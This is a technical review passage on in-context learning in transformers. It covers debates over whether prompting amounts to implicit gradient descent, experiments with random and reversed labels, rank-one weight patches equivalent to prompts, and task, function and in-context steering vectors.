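
| Model | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention scores |
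|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and layer norms trained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The trained model scored no higher than the untrained ones on attention outputs, so the similarity there cannot be evidence of a learned optimization procedure. In-context learning and gradient descent both expose the same network to the same text, which may be enough to push its activations in a common direction. The results for attention scores weaken Dai and colleagues' case less, because the trained model did better on three of the five datasets, and much better on SST5. Deutch and colleagues tested only one trained model, and their measures assume that every layer takes part in the gradient descent, so their results may not rule out a version in which only some layers do.

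### Gradients come from later layers

Deutch and colleagues also point out that in-context learning and fine-tuning differ in how information flows. When a language model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from the layers before it. Fine-tuning computes the error at the end of the network and passes it backwards, so each layer's update also depends on how the layers after it use its output. That information isn't available to a layer during a single forward pass. The problem doesn't arise for the small implicit models of von Oswald and colleagues, whose gradients have a simple formula that one layer can compute.

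To see how much this matters, Deutch and colleagues designed a version of fine-tuning that needs no information from later layers. They used the model's final output matrix to convert each attention layer's output directly into a next-token prediction. They then updated each layer with a gradient step on the error of its own prediction, without passing gradients to any other layer.

Over six datasets, the new method raised the average similarity of the changes in attention outputs from 0.10 to 0.17, and that of the changes in attention scores from 0.27 to 0.34. On AGNews, both similarities fell. The similarity of the raw attention scores fell from 0.44 to 0.28. The new method also makes much larger updates, and Deutch and colleagues could not rule out that the size of the updates accounts for the gains. They call the results mixed, and even the improved similarities are low. The backward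 flow of gradients is a good reason to doubt that a forward pass imitates ordinary fine-tuning, whether or not the new method is the right replacement.

### The order of the demonstrations

Changing the order of the demonstrations often changes a language model's answer. Shen and colleagues use this as an argument against the gradient descent explanation. If prompting a model with demonstrations always gave the same output as training it on them, reordering the demonstrations would change both outputs by the same amount. But gradient descent on the average loss adds up the demonstrations' gradients, so their order doesn't affect the trained model's output.

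They tested this on LLaMA-7B with eight AGNews demonstrations in ten different orders. The output probabilities varied much more across orders with prompting than with fine-tuning. This was also true when they fine-tuned with stochastic gradient descent or Adam, which process demonstrations in small batches and can depend on order. Qwen-7B and GPT-J gave similar results.

Deutch and colleagues reply that one can apply gradient descent to one demonstration at a time, as Dai and colleagues did. Shen and colleagues' experiment doesn't fully answer this reply. They trained for 200 passes over the demonstrations, first measured sensitivity to the order of demonstrations after 20, and found that it declined as training went on. Dai and colleagues made a single pass, where order should matter most. Order also matters in a deep transformer that takes gradient steps on an implicit model if tokens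 can attend only to earlier ones. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against full-batch gradient descent, but weaker evidence against gradient descent on one demonstration at a time.

Shen and colleagues also compared the weights of real models with the published constructions. In the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99% of the entries of $W_K$ and $W_Q$ would be zero at LLaMA's size, and real models have far fewer entries near zero. This is a weak objection, because rotating the activations and adjusting the matrices to match would make the zero entries nonzero without changing what the layer computes. They found that GPT-J's accuracy with demonstrations stayed steady between 310,000 and 380,000 training steps while its weights kept changing. So this accuracy can't depend on a single setting of the weights, though many settings could implement the same algorithm.

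### Different changes to the output

Two methods can reach the same accuracy while changing a model's output in different ways. Shen and colleagues therefore compared a model's ten most probable next tokens after prompting and after fine-tuning. They used LLaMA-7B with one, two, four or eight demonstrations from AGNews, SST-2, CB and RTE (another dataset about whether one statement follows from another). They fine-tuned the whole model in some runs. In others they changed only $W_V$ in one middle or late layer, because von Oswald and colleagues' construction stores the implicit model's weights in that matrix.

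Prompting and fine-tuning agreed less on the top ten tokens than two prompts with the same demonstrations in different orders did. The gap appeared for the whole model and for single layers, and was about the same in GPT2-XL, GPT-Neo and GPT-J, which have between 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. With a single demonstration, one version of fine-tuning usually matched the accuracy of prompting, but which version depended on the dataset.

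One of their own checks weakens this evidence. They also compared models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes, and most pairs had little overlap in their top ten tokens either. If two runs of gradient descent can differ this much, a difference between prompting and gradient descent shows only that prompting doesn't match the particular runs they tried, not that it is something else. They also could not search every set of weights that might serve as the implicit model.

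A more basic difference is that fine-tuning seems to need many more demonstrations than prompting to reach similar accuracy. In Shen and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on eight demonstrations gave an accuracy of 42% on AGNews, 49% on SST-2 and 36% on RTE. (An answer counted as correct only if it was the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so accuracy can be below one half even with two possible labels.) With 512 demonstrations, accuracy rose to 69%, 75% and 65%, which they describe as comparable to prompting with far fewer. Partly because of this gap, they think a prompted model recognizes a task it has already learned.

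### Recognizing a task or learning it

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this idea by giving demonstrations random labels, so a prompt might call a glowing review "negative". They ran six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets, and used two ways of scoring the answers for each model. Most prompts had 16 demonstrations.

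Random labels lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points in nearly every case, with an average loss of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple-choice questions. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences lowered it more, by 3 to 16 points in most settings, and replacing the labels with random English words lowered it by 5 to 16 points under the more usual scoring method. Removing either the inputs or the labels reduced performance to about the level reached with no demonstrations. The prompt seems to have provided information about what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to format them.

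The models' accuracy with random labels is hard to reconcile with gradient descent on a regression problem. If labels of $+1$ and $-1$ are random, the terms $y_ix_i$ in the gradient tend to cancel, so a step from zero weights leaves them almost unchanged. The result is less of a problem for implicit fine-tuning, because one small step on mislabelled reviews would probably still make the words "positive" and "negative" more likely as answers and preserve most of what the model already knew about sentiment. The result therefore rules out the idea that these models got most of their accuracy from the pairing of inputs and labels, but it doesn't rule out every kind of gradient step.

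One of the six models, MetaICL, had extra training on learning from demonstrations. Random labels lowered its performance even less, by 0.1 to 0.9 points. Training on regression prompts pushed small networks towards using the labels, because each prompt had a new rule. MetaICL was trained on ordinary language tasks, where a model can often work out the answer without the labels. So training a network to learn from demonstrations teaches it to use the labels only if the tasks require them.

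*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) calls the two abilities task recognition and task learning. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and the possible labels, without using the pairing between them. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairs. When the labels are random, a model can use only task recognition. To isolate task learning, the paper removes the instructions and replaces the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, so that a negative review might be labeled "1" in one prompt and "0" in the next.

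The experiments covered GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets. With random labels, accuracy stayed about the same as models grew or prompts got longer. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With arbitrary labels, small models did poorly however many demonstrations they had, but large ones kept improving with more demonstrations. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 model and OPT-66B did as well with arbitrary labels as with the real ones.

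Success with arbitrary labels does not by itself show that a model learns by gradient descent. Pan and colleagues note that a model might match "0" to the negative reviews and then use what it learned about sentiment in pretraining. That would be a more advanced form of task recognition, in which the model learns from the demonstrations only which symbol stands for which familiar class.

### Larger models depend more on the labels

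*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), by a team at Google, used reversed labels instead of random ones. The team gave each model 16 demonstrations per class and scored its answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the reversed labels perfectly would get 0%. Accuracy fell from 90.3% to 22.5% for OpenAI's text-davinci-002, and to 31% for the largest PaLM model, which has 540 billion parameters. Small models hardly changed their answers, and GPT-3 models dropped to chance but not below it.

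Flan-PaLM models, which are PaLM models trained further to follow instructions, never fell below chance. Yet they were better than PaLM at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". The extra training improved their ability to learn a new mapping, but strengthened their existing associations even more.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth disagree with Min and colleagues about random labels in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023). They used as many demonstrations as would fit and measured the probability that a model gave to the correct label, which can change a lot while the top answer stays the same. When a LLaMA-2 or Falcon model could do the task at all, random labels almost always lowered this probability. The largest LLaMA-2 model, with 70 billion parameters, did worse with random labels on all nine tasks. Kossen and colleagues attribute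 the earlier result partly to small models and short prompts.

They also tested a task that could not have been in any model's training data. Two of the researchers collected their private messages to each other, and the models had to identify who wrote each one. Every model except a small Falcon model did better than chance. A model may have learned in training how writing styles generally differ, but it could only have learned these two styles from the prompt. Success on this task is better evidence of task learning than success with arbitrary labels, because the task requires more than renaming familiar classes.

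With reversed labels, the models of Kossen and colleagues partly followed the demonstrations and then stopped improving. Even with a full prompt, they remained less certain than with the true labels. Kossen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning differs from conventional learning, which should eventually follow any consistent labels. But a fixed number of gradient steps could also end before the model fully fit the labels. In the earlier one-weight regression example, one step moved the answer only halfway to the correct one, and repeating the two demonstrations a hundred times would not change that, because the step uses their average. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so we would expect a plateau if each layer took one small step.

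Kossen and colleagues found another departure from full-batch gradient descent. They gave models prompts with equal numbers of true and reversed labels, switching from one kind to the other partway through. The models favoured whichever kind came closer to the query. Gradient descent on the average loss would weigh both equally, whereas sequential steps that partly overwrite earlier ones would favour the more recent labels.

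### Tests since 2024

Most of these comparisons use models that are now old. Later work has looked at how task recognition and task learning develop and where in a model they are located. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, followed models through pre-training and found that the two abilities compete. Models did worse with demonstrations when the competition was stronger. When Wang and colleagues combined two small models to draw on both abilities, the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

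*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces task recognition and task learning to different attention heads. Removing one set of heads destroyed the models' ability to recognize the task. Removing the other mainly made them choose the wrong label from the correct set of labels. If that separation is sound, whether in-context learning as a whole is gradient descent may be the wrong question, since the heads that recognize the task could work differently from the heads that use the input-label pairs. The ablations show that the second set of heads matters for accuracy, but not what loss, if any, it reduces.

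*Can Gradient Descent Simulate Prompting?* (2025) addresses the reverse question. It describes an attempt to train models so that a gradient step on new information has the same effect as putting that information in the prompt. Such training would hardly be needed if ordinary fine-tuning already did this.

The most controlled recent comparison comes from Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They invented languages so that no model could recognize the task from its training data. In one, the "words" are the digits 1 to 9, and layers of rules determine which strings are grammatical. They tested 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, and gave each model 1 to 1,024 example strings, either in the prompt or as training data for up to 50 passes.

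A prompted model and a fine-tuned one receive different inputs, so their probabilities are hard to compare directly. Ghosh and colleagues instead checked whether each model gave grammatical strings a higher probability than ungrammatical ones, including those only a few edits away from being grammatical.

Fine-tuning was usually better than prompting on new strings from the same language, although a few models did almost as well with a prompt. Dai and colleagues and Shen and colleagues had found the opposite on sentiment and news. One likely reason is that a model prompted with film reviews can use what it already knows, which doesn't help with an invented language. The amount of training also differed, since Dai and colleagues fine-tuned for one pass. The two methods did equally well on different but related languages.

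Prompting also depended on details that made no difference to fine-tuning. Performance with a prompt varied widely between models, and it changed when Ghosh and colleagues wrote the same language with different tokens. They also measured the correlation between the probabilities that prompting and fine-tuning gave to the same strings. The probabilities were similar while both methods had learned the language only partly, and diverged as both improved with more examples. Some of the early similarity may arise only because both methods start from the same pre-trained model. If prompting were equivalent to fine-tuning, the agreement should have lasted as the models learned more.

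## Rewriting a prompt as a change of weights

Dherin and colleagues avoid Dai and colleagues' linear approximation by changing the weights of the feed-forward network that comes after attention. They prove that, for any one query, a small change to these weights gives exactly the same output as including the demonstrations in the prompt. The proof doesn't depend on how attention works, and the prompt can be any text.

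### The context vector and the rank-one update

Consider a single transformer block, and the last token of the query. Let $a$ be the attention output for this token without the demonstrations, and $a_C$ the output with them. Dherin and colleagues call the difference the context vector:

$$\delta = a_C - a.$$

The feed-forward network works on each token separately, so the demonstrations can affect the block's output for this token only through $\delta$.

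The network begins by multiplying its input by a weight matrix $W$. With the demonstrations it computes $Wa_C$, which equals $Wa + W\delta$. To get the same result from $a$ alone, one needs a matrix $\Delta W$ with $\Delta W a = W\delta$, and the theorem gives

$$\Delta W = \frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Since $a^\top a = \lVert a\rVert^2$, we get $(W+\Delta W)a = Wa + W\delta = Wa_C$. The rest of the block then computes the same output as it does with the full prompt. The matrix $\Delta W$ has rank one because it is a single outer product. The formula also works if only part of the prompt is removed, and $a$ is then the attention output with the remaining part.

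For example, let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad a=(1,2),\qquad a_C=(3,1).$$

With the demonstrations, the network computes $Wa_C = (3,4)$. The context vector is $(2,-1)$, which $W$ turns into $(2,1)$, and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is 5. The update is therefore

$$\Delta W=\frac15\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0.8\\0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix},$$

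and multiplying $W+\Delta W$ by $(1,2)$ gives $(3,4)$, as required.

The matrix with rows $(2,0)$ and $(1,0)$ also turns $(1,2)$ into $(2,1)$, but its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is about 2.24, while the norm of $\Delta W$ is 1. No matrix that turns $(1,2)$ into $(2,1)$ has a smaller norm than $\Delta W$. Each row must have a particular dot product with $a$, and the shortest vector with a given dot product points along $a$, because any part perpendicular to $a$ adds length without changing the product. Every row of the smallest matrix is therefore a multiple of $a$, which also explains why the rank is one. Dherin and colleagues prove this with Lagrange multipliers and show that the smallest matrix is unique.

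This choice leaves the network's response to inputs perpendicular to $a$ unchanged, but it also makes the update unsuitable for other queries. Suppose a second query has the attention output $(2,-1)$ without the demonstrations. Multiplying $\Delta W$ by this vector gives zero, so the patched network answers the second query as it would without demonstrations, and that query needs its own update.

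### Skip connections add a vector

In a real transformer, the block adds the feed-forward network's output to the activation, through what engineers call a skip connection. Leaving out normalization, the block computes

$$a + W'g(Wa+b)+b',$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function, $W'$ is a second weight matrix, and $b$ and $b'$ are biases. The attention output now appears twice. The matrix $\Delta W$ corrects the input to $g$, but the first term is still $a$ when it should be $a_C$. Dherin and colleagues fix this by adding the context vector to the last bias, so the full update has two parts:

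$$\Delta W=\frac{(W\delta)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2},\qquad \Delta b'=\delta.$$

In the example, the bias changes by $(2,-1)$.

The result extends to a stack of blocks. Once the first block is patched, the second block receives the same input for the query as it would with the demonstrations, so one can calculate its patch in the same way and repeat this for each later block.

Dherin and colleagues liken the bias change to a steering vector, since both add a vector to an activation. They liken the matrix part to model editing, particularly ROME, a 2022 method that changes a fact stored in a language model by adding a rank-one matrix to a feed-forward layer. They suggest that steering and model editing may both act on the mechanism a model uses to adapt to its prompt.

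### How far the likeness to steering goes

For a single query, the likeness is closer than the two-part formula suggests. If an experimenter adds $\delta$ to the activation immediately after attention, $a$ becomes $a_C$ in both places, with no need for a matrix. The formula needs its matrix part only because the bias $b'$ is added after the feed-forward network, too late to affect the network's input. But this exact match follows from the definition of $\delta$ as the difference between two activations. Adding that difference would reproduce a change from any cause, so we learn nothing specific about prompts from the match.

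Steering vectors are useful because the same vector works on many inputs. The context vector, however, changes with each query and layer, and calculating it requires first running the model with the demonstrations. It also differs from the usual difference-of-means vector, which includes everything earlier layers contributed to the difference between two activations. In the patched stack, the earlier patches have already reproduced those contributions, so each layer's $\delta$ contains only what attention in that layer adds.

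The theorem would help explain steering if context vectors for different queries were nearly the same. It gives no reason to expect that, so whether they are has to be tested by experiment.

### Gradient descent, one token at a time

Dherin and colleagues also describe the update as the result of gradient descent. They add the prompt's tokens one at a time and calculate the patched weights after each. Let $A_i$ be the attention output for the query when the prompt contains the first $i$ tokens, so that $A_0 = a$. Adding token $i+1$ changes the patched weights by

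$$W_{i+1}-W_i=\frac{W_0(A_{i+1}-A_i)\,a^\top}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

This is a gradient step with learning rate $1/\lVert a\rVert^2$ on the loss

$$L_i(W)=\operatorname{trace}(\Delta_i^\top W),\qquad \Delta_i=W_0(A_i-A_{i+1})\,a^\top.$$

This trace is the sum of the products of matching entries of $W$ and $\Delta_i$, so its gradient with respect to $W$ is $\Delta_i$ for every $W$.

Dherin and colleagues note that any sequence of additive updates can take this form. Suppose a weight goes from 0 to 5 and then to −2, for whatever reason. With a learning rate of 1, the first move is a gradient step on the loss $-5w$ and the second is a gradient step on $7w$. Neither loss has a minimum, and each can be written down only after its move is known. The result is therefore not evidence that a model reduces its error on the demonstrations.

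They also give a case with linear attention in which a real least-squares loss appears. The matrices of Proposition 1 show how this can happen. With them, the context vector is zero except in the label's position. That entry is, up to sign, the change that one gradient step on the squared error makes to the answer of the small linear model implicit in attention. Each new demonstration adds a term to this entry, and the rank-one patch passes the total on to the feed-forward network. However, the squared error is that of the small model, while the patch changes the weights of the feed-forward network. The loss appears because the value matrix computes errors. The theorem also holds for other attention weights, but there may then be no such loss.

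A different way of processing the prompt starts by removing its first token and absorbing that token's effect into the weights while the rest of the prompt stays in place. Repeating this for all $n$ tokens gives

$$W_n=W_0(I+h_1M_1)(I+h_2M_2)\cdots(I+h_nM_n),$$

where each $M_i$ is a rank-one matrix and each $h_i$ is a number. Dherin and colleagues hope to develop this into a theory of prompts in which joining two pieces of text corresponds to multiplying matrices. One obstacle is that each $M_i$ depends on the query and on the tokens that follow token $i$, so the same phrase has different matrices in different prompts.

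### Tests on small transformers

Dherin and colleagues tested the theorem on a ten-layer transformer trained on regression prompts with two-dimensional inputs. They compared each block's output in a normal run with its output in a run with patched weights and no demonstrations. Over 100 test tasks, the outputs agreed to about $10^{-6}$, a difference small enough to be rounding error. This confirms the algebra and the code, but it isn't evidence of learning, because the theorem holds for any weights, including random ones.

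In a more informative experiment, they compared the implicit updates with fine-tuning. They fine-tuned $W$ in a trained one-layer transformer, taking one gradient step per demonstration, and calculated the implicit update for the same demonstrations. The test loss fell similarly under both procedures, and the updates pointed in similar directions. This suggests that the implicit update resembles real learning in this network. However, the network is small, and other transformers were already known to behave like gradient descent on its training task. Deutch and colleagues found that untrained language models could score as high as trained ones on a related measure of similarity, so a comparison with an untrained network would be a useful control here.

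They then replaced attention with a recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and keeps a running state. With attention, the change that each additional demonstration made to the implicit weights shrank towards zero, while with the recurrent network the changes stayed large and erratic. Dherin and colleagues suggest that this explains why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. But $W_0$ and $a$ are the same at every step, so the size of each change depends only on how much the new token alters the layer's output. Softmax attention takes a weighted average, and adding a hundredth item to an average usually changes it less than adding a second. The changes could therefore shrink even in a network that learned nothing useful from its prompt.

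### One patch for many queries

A patch that works for only one query has no practical use, because calculating it requires the full prompt. Dherin and colleagues therefore look for a single matrix that comes as close as possible to the right result for $K$ different queries. They call it a thought patch. If query $k$ has attention output $a_k$ without the demonstrations and context vector $\delta_k$, the thought patch is the matrix $M$ that minimizes

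$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert Ma_k-W\delta_k\rVert^2.$$

This is ordinary least-squares regression, and when the vectors $a_k$ span the whole space, the solution is

$$M=\Big(\sum_k W\delta_k a_k^\top\Big)\Big(\sum_k a_ka_k^\top\Big)^{-1}.$$

They fitted patches on between 1 and 100 queries for a one-layer regression transformer, then tested them on 100 new queries. With few queries, the patch fitted those queries but did poorly on new ones. With more, the gap between fitted and new queries narrowed, and the patched network's accuracy on new queries approached that of the original network with the demonstrations in its prompt. Regression is a favourable case for such a patch because the correct answer grows in proportion to the query, as does the output of a fixed matrix.

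Mazzawi and colleagues applied the method to Gemma 3 1B, a Google language model with about a billion parameters. They mostly replaced instructions, such as "Sum the numbers:", and not demonstrations. For each of a few example inputs, they recorded the attention outputs with the instruction in the prompt, ran the model again without it, and fitted a vector and a matrix at each layer to the remaining difference. Five or ten examples were enough for most tasks. The scores, in per cent, were:

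| Task | Instruction in prompt | Patch, no instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Add or multiply three digits | 100 | 100 |
| Translate French words | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| Translate Spanish words | 98.4 | 95.0 |
| Name a country's capital | 79.0 | 47.6 |
| Look up a value in an invented 32-entry dictionary | 100 | 91 |

The translation scores measure similarity of meaning, and the others count correct answers. In another test, the model had to rewrite toxic comments politely. The patch reduced the share of toxic outputs from 91% to 6%, about as much as the instruction did, although the rewritten comments were somewhat less similar to the reference versions.

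The dictionary results depended heavily on wording. When Mazzawi and colleagues rephrased the questions, accuracy fell from 100% to 83% for a dictionary with four entries and from 91% to 43% for one with 32. They attribute this to overfitting. The patch had captured how the model looks up an entry when a question is worded in certain ways, and this carried over only partly to other wordings with the same meaning.

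Their best single vector, the thought vector, is the average of the context vectors. It equals the average attention output with the instruction minus the average without it, which is the difference-of-means recipe for steering. Mazzawi and colleagues present this as a theoretical justification for the recipe, but it is incomplete because the average is the best least-squares summary of any set of vectors, however scattered. If half the context vectors were $(1,0)$ and the other half $(-1,0)$, their average would be zero, and adding it would do nothing. The recipe works only if the vectors have a large component in common. These experiments don't measure that directly, since the patches combine the thought vector with a matrix.

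### Other tokens, other blocks and modern architectures

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the theorem to every token position and every block. It also corrected an early version of the theorem, whose treatment of skip connections left part of the activation out of the feed-forward network's input. The general formula replaces $a$ and $a_C$ with the feed-forward network's inputs in the two runs, after any normalization. The change to the bias is still the difference between the two activations before normalization. On regression tasks, a five-layer transformer matched the formula closely.

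They also measured whether the matrix updates in different blocks point in similar directions, and found no consistent alignment for the last token. But the matrices might not align even if the context vectors were identical in every block, because the rows of $\Delta W$ correspond to hidden units of the feed-forward network, and the order of those units is arbitrary in each block. The result is therefore not necessarily evidence against using one steering vector at several layers.

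Many current language models have no output bias to which one could add the context vector. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, worked out what can take its place. They divide the problem into two requirements, which they call input controllability and output controllability. Some change of weights must make the feed-forward network respond to $a$ as it would to $a_C$, and some change must add any desired vector to its output. The rank-one formula meets the first requirement in any network that begins by multiplying its input by matrices. How to meet the second depends on the architecture:

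- In models such as Llama and Falcon, the feed-forward network ends with a weight matrix, and a second rank-one patch to that matrix adds $\delta$.
- Gemma normalizes the network's output to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a trained scale. Changing each scale by the matching entry of $\delta$, divided by the normalized output, adds the right amount. If the normalized output is $(0.5,-2)$ and $\delta$ is $(2,-1)$, for instance, the scales must rise by 4 and 0.5.

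In these models, the update therefore contains no added vector, and the part that Dherin and colleagues liken to steering becomes another matrix or a rescaling. The output must still shift by $\delta$, but this doesn't require a bias. If a block normalized its output and had no trainable scales, an exact patch could be impossible, because the network's output would have a fixed maximum size while the context vector could be any size. Goldwaser and colleagues know of no real model built this way.

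They tested the patches by asking Gemma 3 1B to write a weather forecast for Mars as a slightly annoyed robot. Before each new token, they recalculated the patches to absorb the prompt and everything generated so far, then compared the patched model's next token with the original's. With 32-bit numbers, every token matched. With less precise 16-bit numbers, 87.5% matched, because the method divides by outputs that can be close to zero. A version that makes most of the change in a weight matrix matched every token even in 16-bit. The patches also reproduced every token for Falcon-7B, and they worked for a larger Gemma model with an image in its prompt.

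Goldwaser and colleagues point out that infinitely many other updates would give the same output. In principle, patching only the last layer is enough, but rounding errors make this unreliable in practice. They prefer small rank-one patches spread over many layers because these are easier to interpret. The location and form of the patch are therefore partly the researchers' choice and do not show where a model stores information from its prompt. The researchers also state that the equivalence doesn't imply that a transformer carries out this learning algorithm.

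### Exact conversion for linear attention

In a transformer with linear attention, adding a fixed matrix to each layer can replace a prompt's demonstrations for every query. *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the dual form, in which the demonstrations add $Bq$ to the output for a token with attention query $q$. Here $B$ is the matrix that Dai and colleagues named $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$. It doesn't depend on $q$, so one can calculate it once, store it in the layer as an extra parameter and delete the demonstrations. If tokens attend only to earlier ones, the query can't affect the demonstrations' keys and values at any layer, so a single run over the demonstrations gives the right $B$ for every layer. The method is simplest when the model encodes the distances between tokens rather than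 their absolute positions, because deleting the demonstrations then leaves the query's encoding unchanged.

The extra parameter is necessary because the existing attention weights can't absorb $B$. If all the remaining activations were zero, the keys and values would be zero for any key and value matrices, but the demonstrations would still contribute $B$. Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint, since it shows that feed-forward weights can absorb a prompt even though attention weights can't. But the comparison is uneven, because Chen and colleagues require one change that works for every query, while the rank-one patch only has to work for one query. Dherin and colleagues accept that no single fixed update is exact for transformer blocks in general.

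Chen and colleagues found an exact and permanent replacement for the demonstrations, but it is a matrix $B$, whose contribution $Bq$ varies with the query $q$. So even when a prompt converts most cleanly into parameters, adding a fixed vector to the attention output can't generally have the same effect as the demonstrations.

Chen and colleagues confirmed the conversion on linear-attention models of several sizes, with relative errors in the output scores from about $3\times10^{-7}$ to $4\times10^{-6}$. They also trained a 12-layer model on sequences of letters in which certain letters each had a fixed successor, chosen at random for each sequence. The model predicted the successor correctly 99.95% of the time with examples in the prompt, 2.23% without them, and 99.95% again after conversion.

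Softmax attention doesn't separate in this way, because the weight of each demonstration depends on the query through an exponential. For GPT-2, Chen and colleagues approximated the exponential with a kernel that does separate, and stored the resulting matrix. The relative error in the output scores was 16.6% when they deleted the prompt without converting it, and 9.2% when they converted it first. In one example, the deleted prompt stated that Bill Gates was born in Seattle. The converted model continued "He is the CEO of" with "Microsoft", while the unconverted model continued it with the name of a cryptocurrency exchange.

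## Vectors taken from prompts that carry a task

Mazzawi and colleagues derived their thought vector from a theorem about transformer blocks. Two years earlier, in 2023, other researchers had introduced three methods for replacing demonstrations with a vector, without relying on such a theorem. In different ways, they copied activations from a run with demonstrations into a run without them, and the model often still did the task.

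### Task vectors

Given the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a language model can answer "Yellow". Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model works in two stages. The earlier layers compress the demonstrations into one vector at the final arrow, and the later layers apply that vector to the query. They tested this as follows:

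1. Write a prompt with the demonstrations and a dummy query, such as "Plum →".
2. Run the model and record the activation of the last arrow at some layer $L$. This is the task vector.
3. Run the model on a new prompt that contains only the real query, "Corn →".
4. At layer $L$, replace the arrow's activation with the task vector, and let the remaining layers finish.

The first prompt needs a dummy query because an activation recorded with the real query might already include the answer. In the second run, "Corn" keeps its own activations and the later layers can still attend to them, so one vector can lead to different answers for different queries.

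Hendel and colleagues used 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, plurals, capital cities and simple operations on letters and lists. They ran seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, and chose $L$ for each by trying every layer on separate data. The best layer was always in the middle part of the model. With the task vector, the models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy of ordinary prompting, while accuracy without demonstrations or a vector was 10–20%.

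Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector from one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. When the demonstrations picked the last item of a list, LLaMA 7B normally did the same 95% of the time. After the researchers inserted a vector for picking the first item, the model picked the first item 78% of the time. So the later layers relied mainly on the arrow's activation, although they could still attend to the demonstrations.

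### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, began by averaging the last token's activation over many prompts about antonyms. Adding this average at layer 12 of GPT-J made the model produce antonyms without demonstrations, but only 24% of the time. To get a stronger vector, they looked for the attention heads that carry the task:

1. For each task, run the model on prompts with demonstrations and average every head's output at the last token.
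2. Shuffle the answers among the demonstrations, so that they no longer show the task.
3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.
4. Average this rise over many tasks and keep the heads with the largest effect. For GPT-J they kept 10 of 448.
5. For the task of interest, sum the averages of those heads. The sum is the function vector.

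They added the vector to the last token's activation about a third of the way through the network. Averaged over six tasks, accuracy in per cent was:

| Model | Shuffled demonstrations | Shuffled, with vector | No demonstrations | No demonstrations, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

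These figures include only queries that the model answered correctly with ten demonstrations, so 100% would mean that the vector fully replaced ordinary prompting. The shuffled prompts still show what form the answers take, which probably explains why the vector worked better with them.

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed "The word 'x' means" with an antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55% of the time with it. Adding a vector in a late layer had little effect, which suggests that the vector triggers computation in the layers that follow. Todd and colleagues also built vectors that favoured the same 100 top words as the originals, but for most tasks these were not good substitutes.

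Some function vectors can be added and subtracted to make a vector for another task. Todd and colleagues took the vector for copying the last item of a list, added the one for naming the capital of the first country in a list, and subtracted the one for copying the first item. GPT-J named the last country's capital 60% of the time with the combined vector, 32% when prompted with ten demonstrations, and 15% with a vector extracted directly for that task. The same arithmetic failed for translating the last item into French, scoring 6% against 45% for ordinary prompting.

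These experiments show that the vector can replace demonstrations, but a model given demonstrations might still use something else. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested this by disabling heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Disabling the heads that carry function vectors substantially lowered accuracy on prompts with demonstrations. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the main function-vector heads intact lowered accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Induction heads mattered more for how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is the measure Olsson and colleagues used when they linked induction heads to in-context learning.

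### In-context vectors

Liu, Ye, Xing and Zou introduced in-context vectors, which are computed from pairs of texts, such as a rude sentence and a polite version of it. According to *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024), the method runs the model on both texts in each pair, finds the main direction in which their activations differ, and multiplies it by a chosen strength. It then adds the result to the activation of every token at every layer. This is close to the difference-of-means method, which other researchers have interpreted as a gradient.

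| Method | What it reads | Where it inserts the vector | Replaces or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | One activation at the last arrow | The same layer, at the new prompt's arrow | Replaces |
| Function vector | Average outputs of selected heads at the last token | One layer, at the last token | Adds |
| In-context vector | Differences between paired texts | Every layer and every token | Adds |

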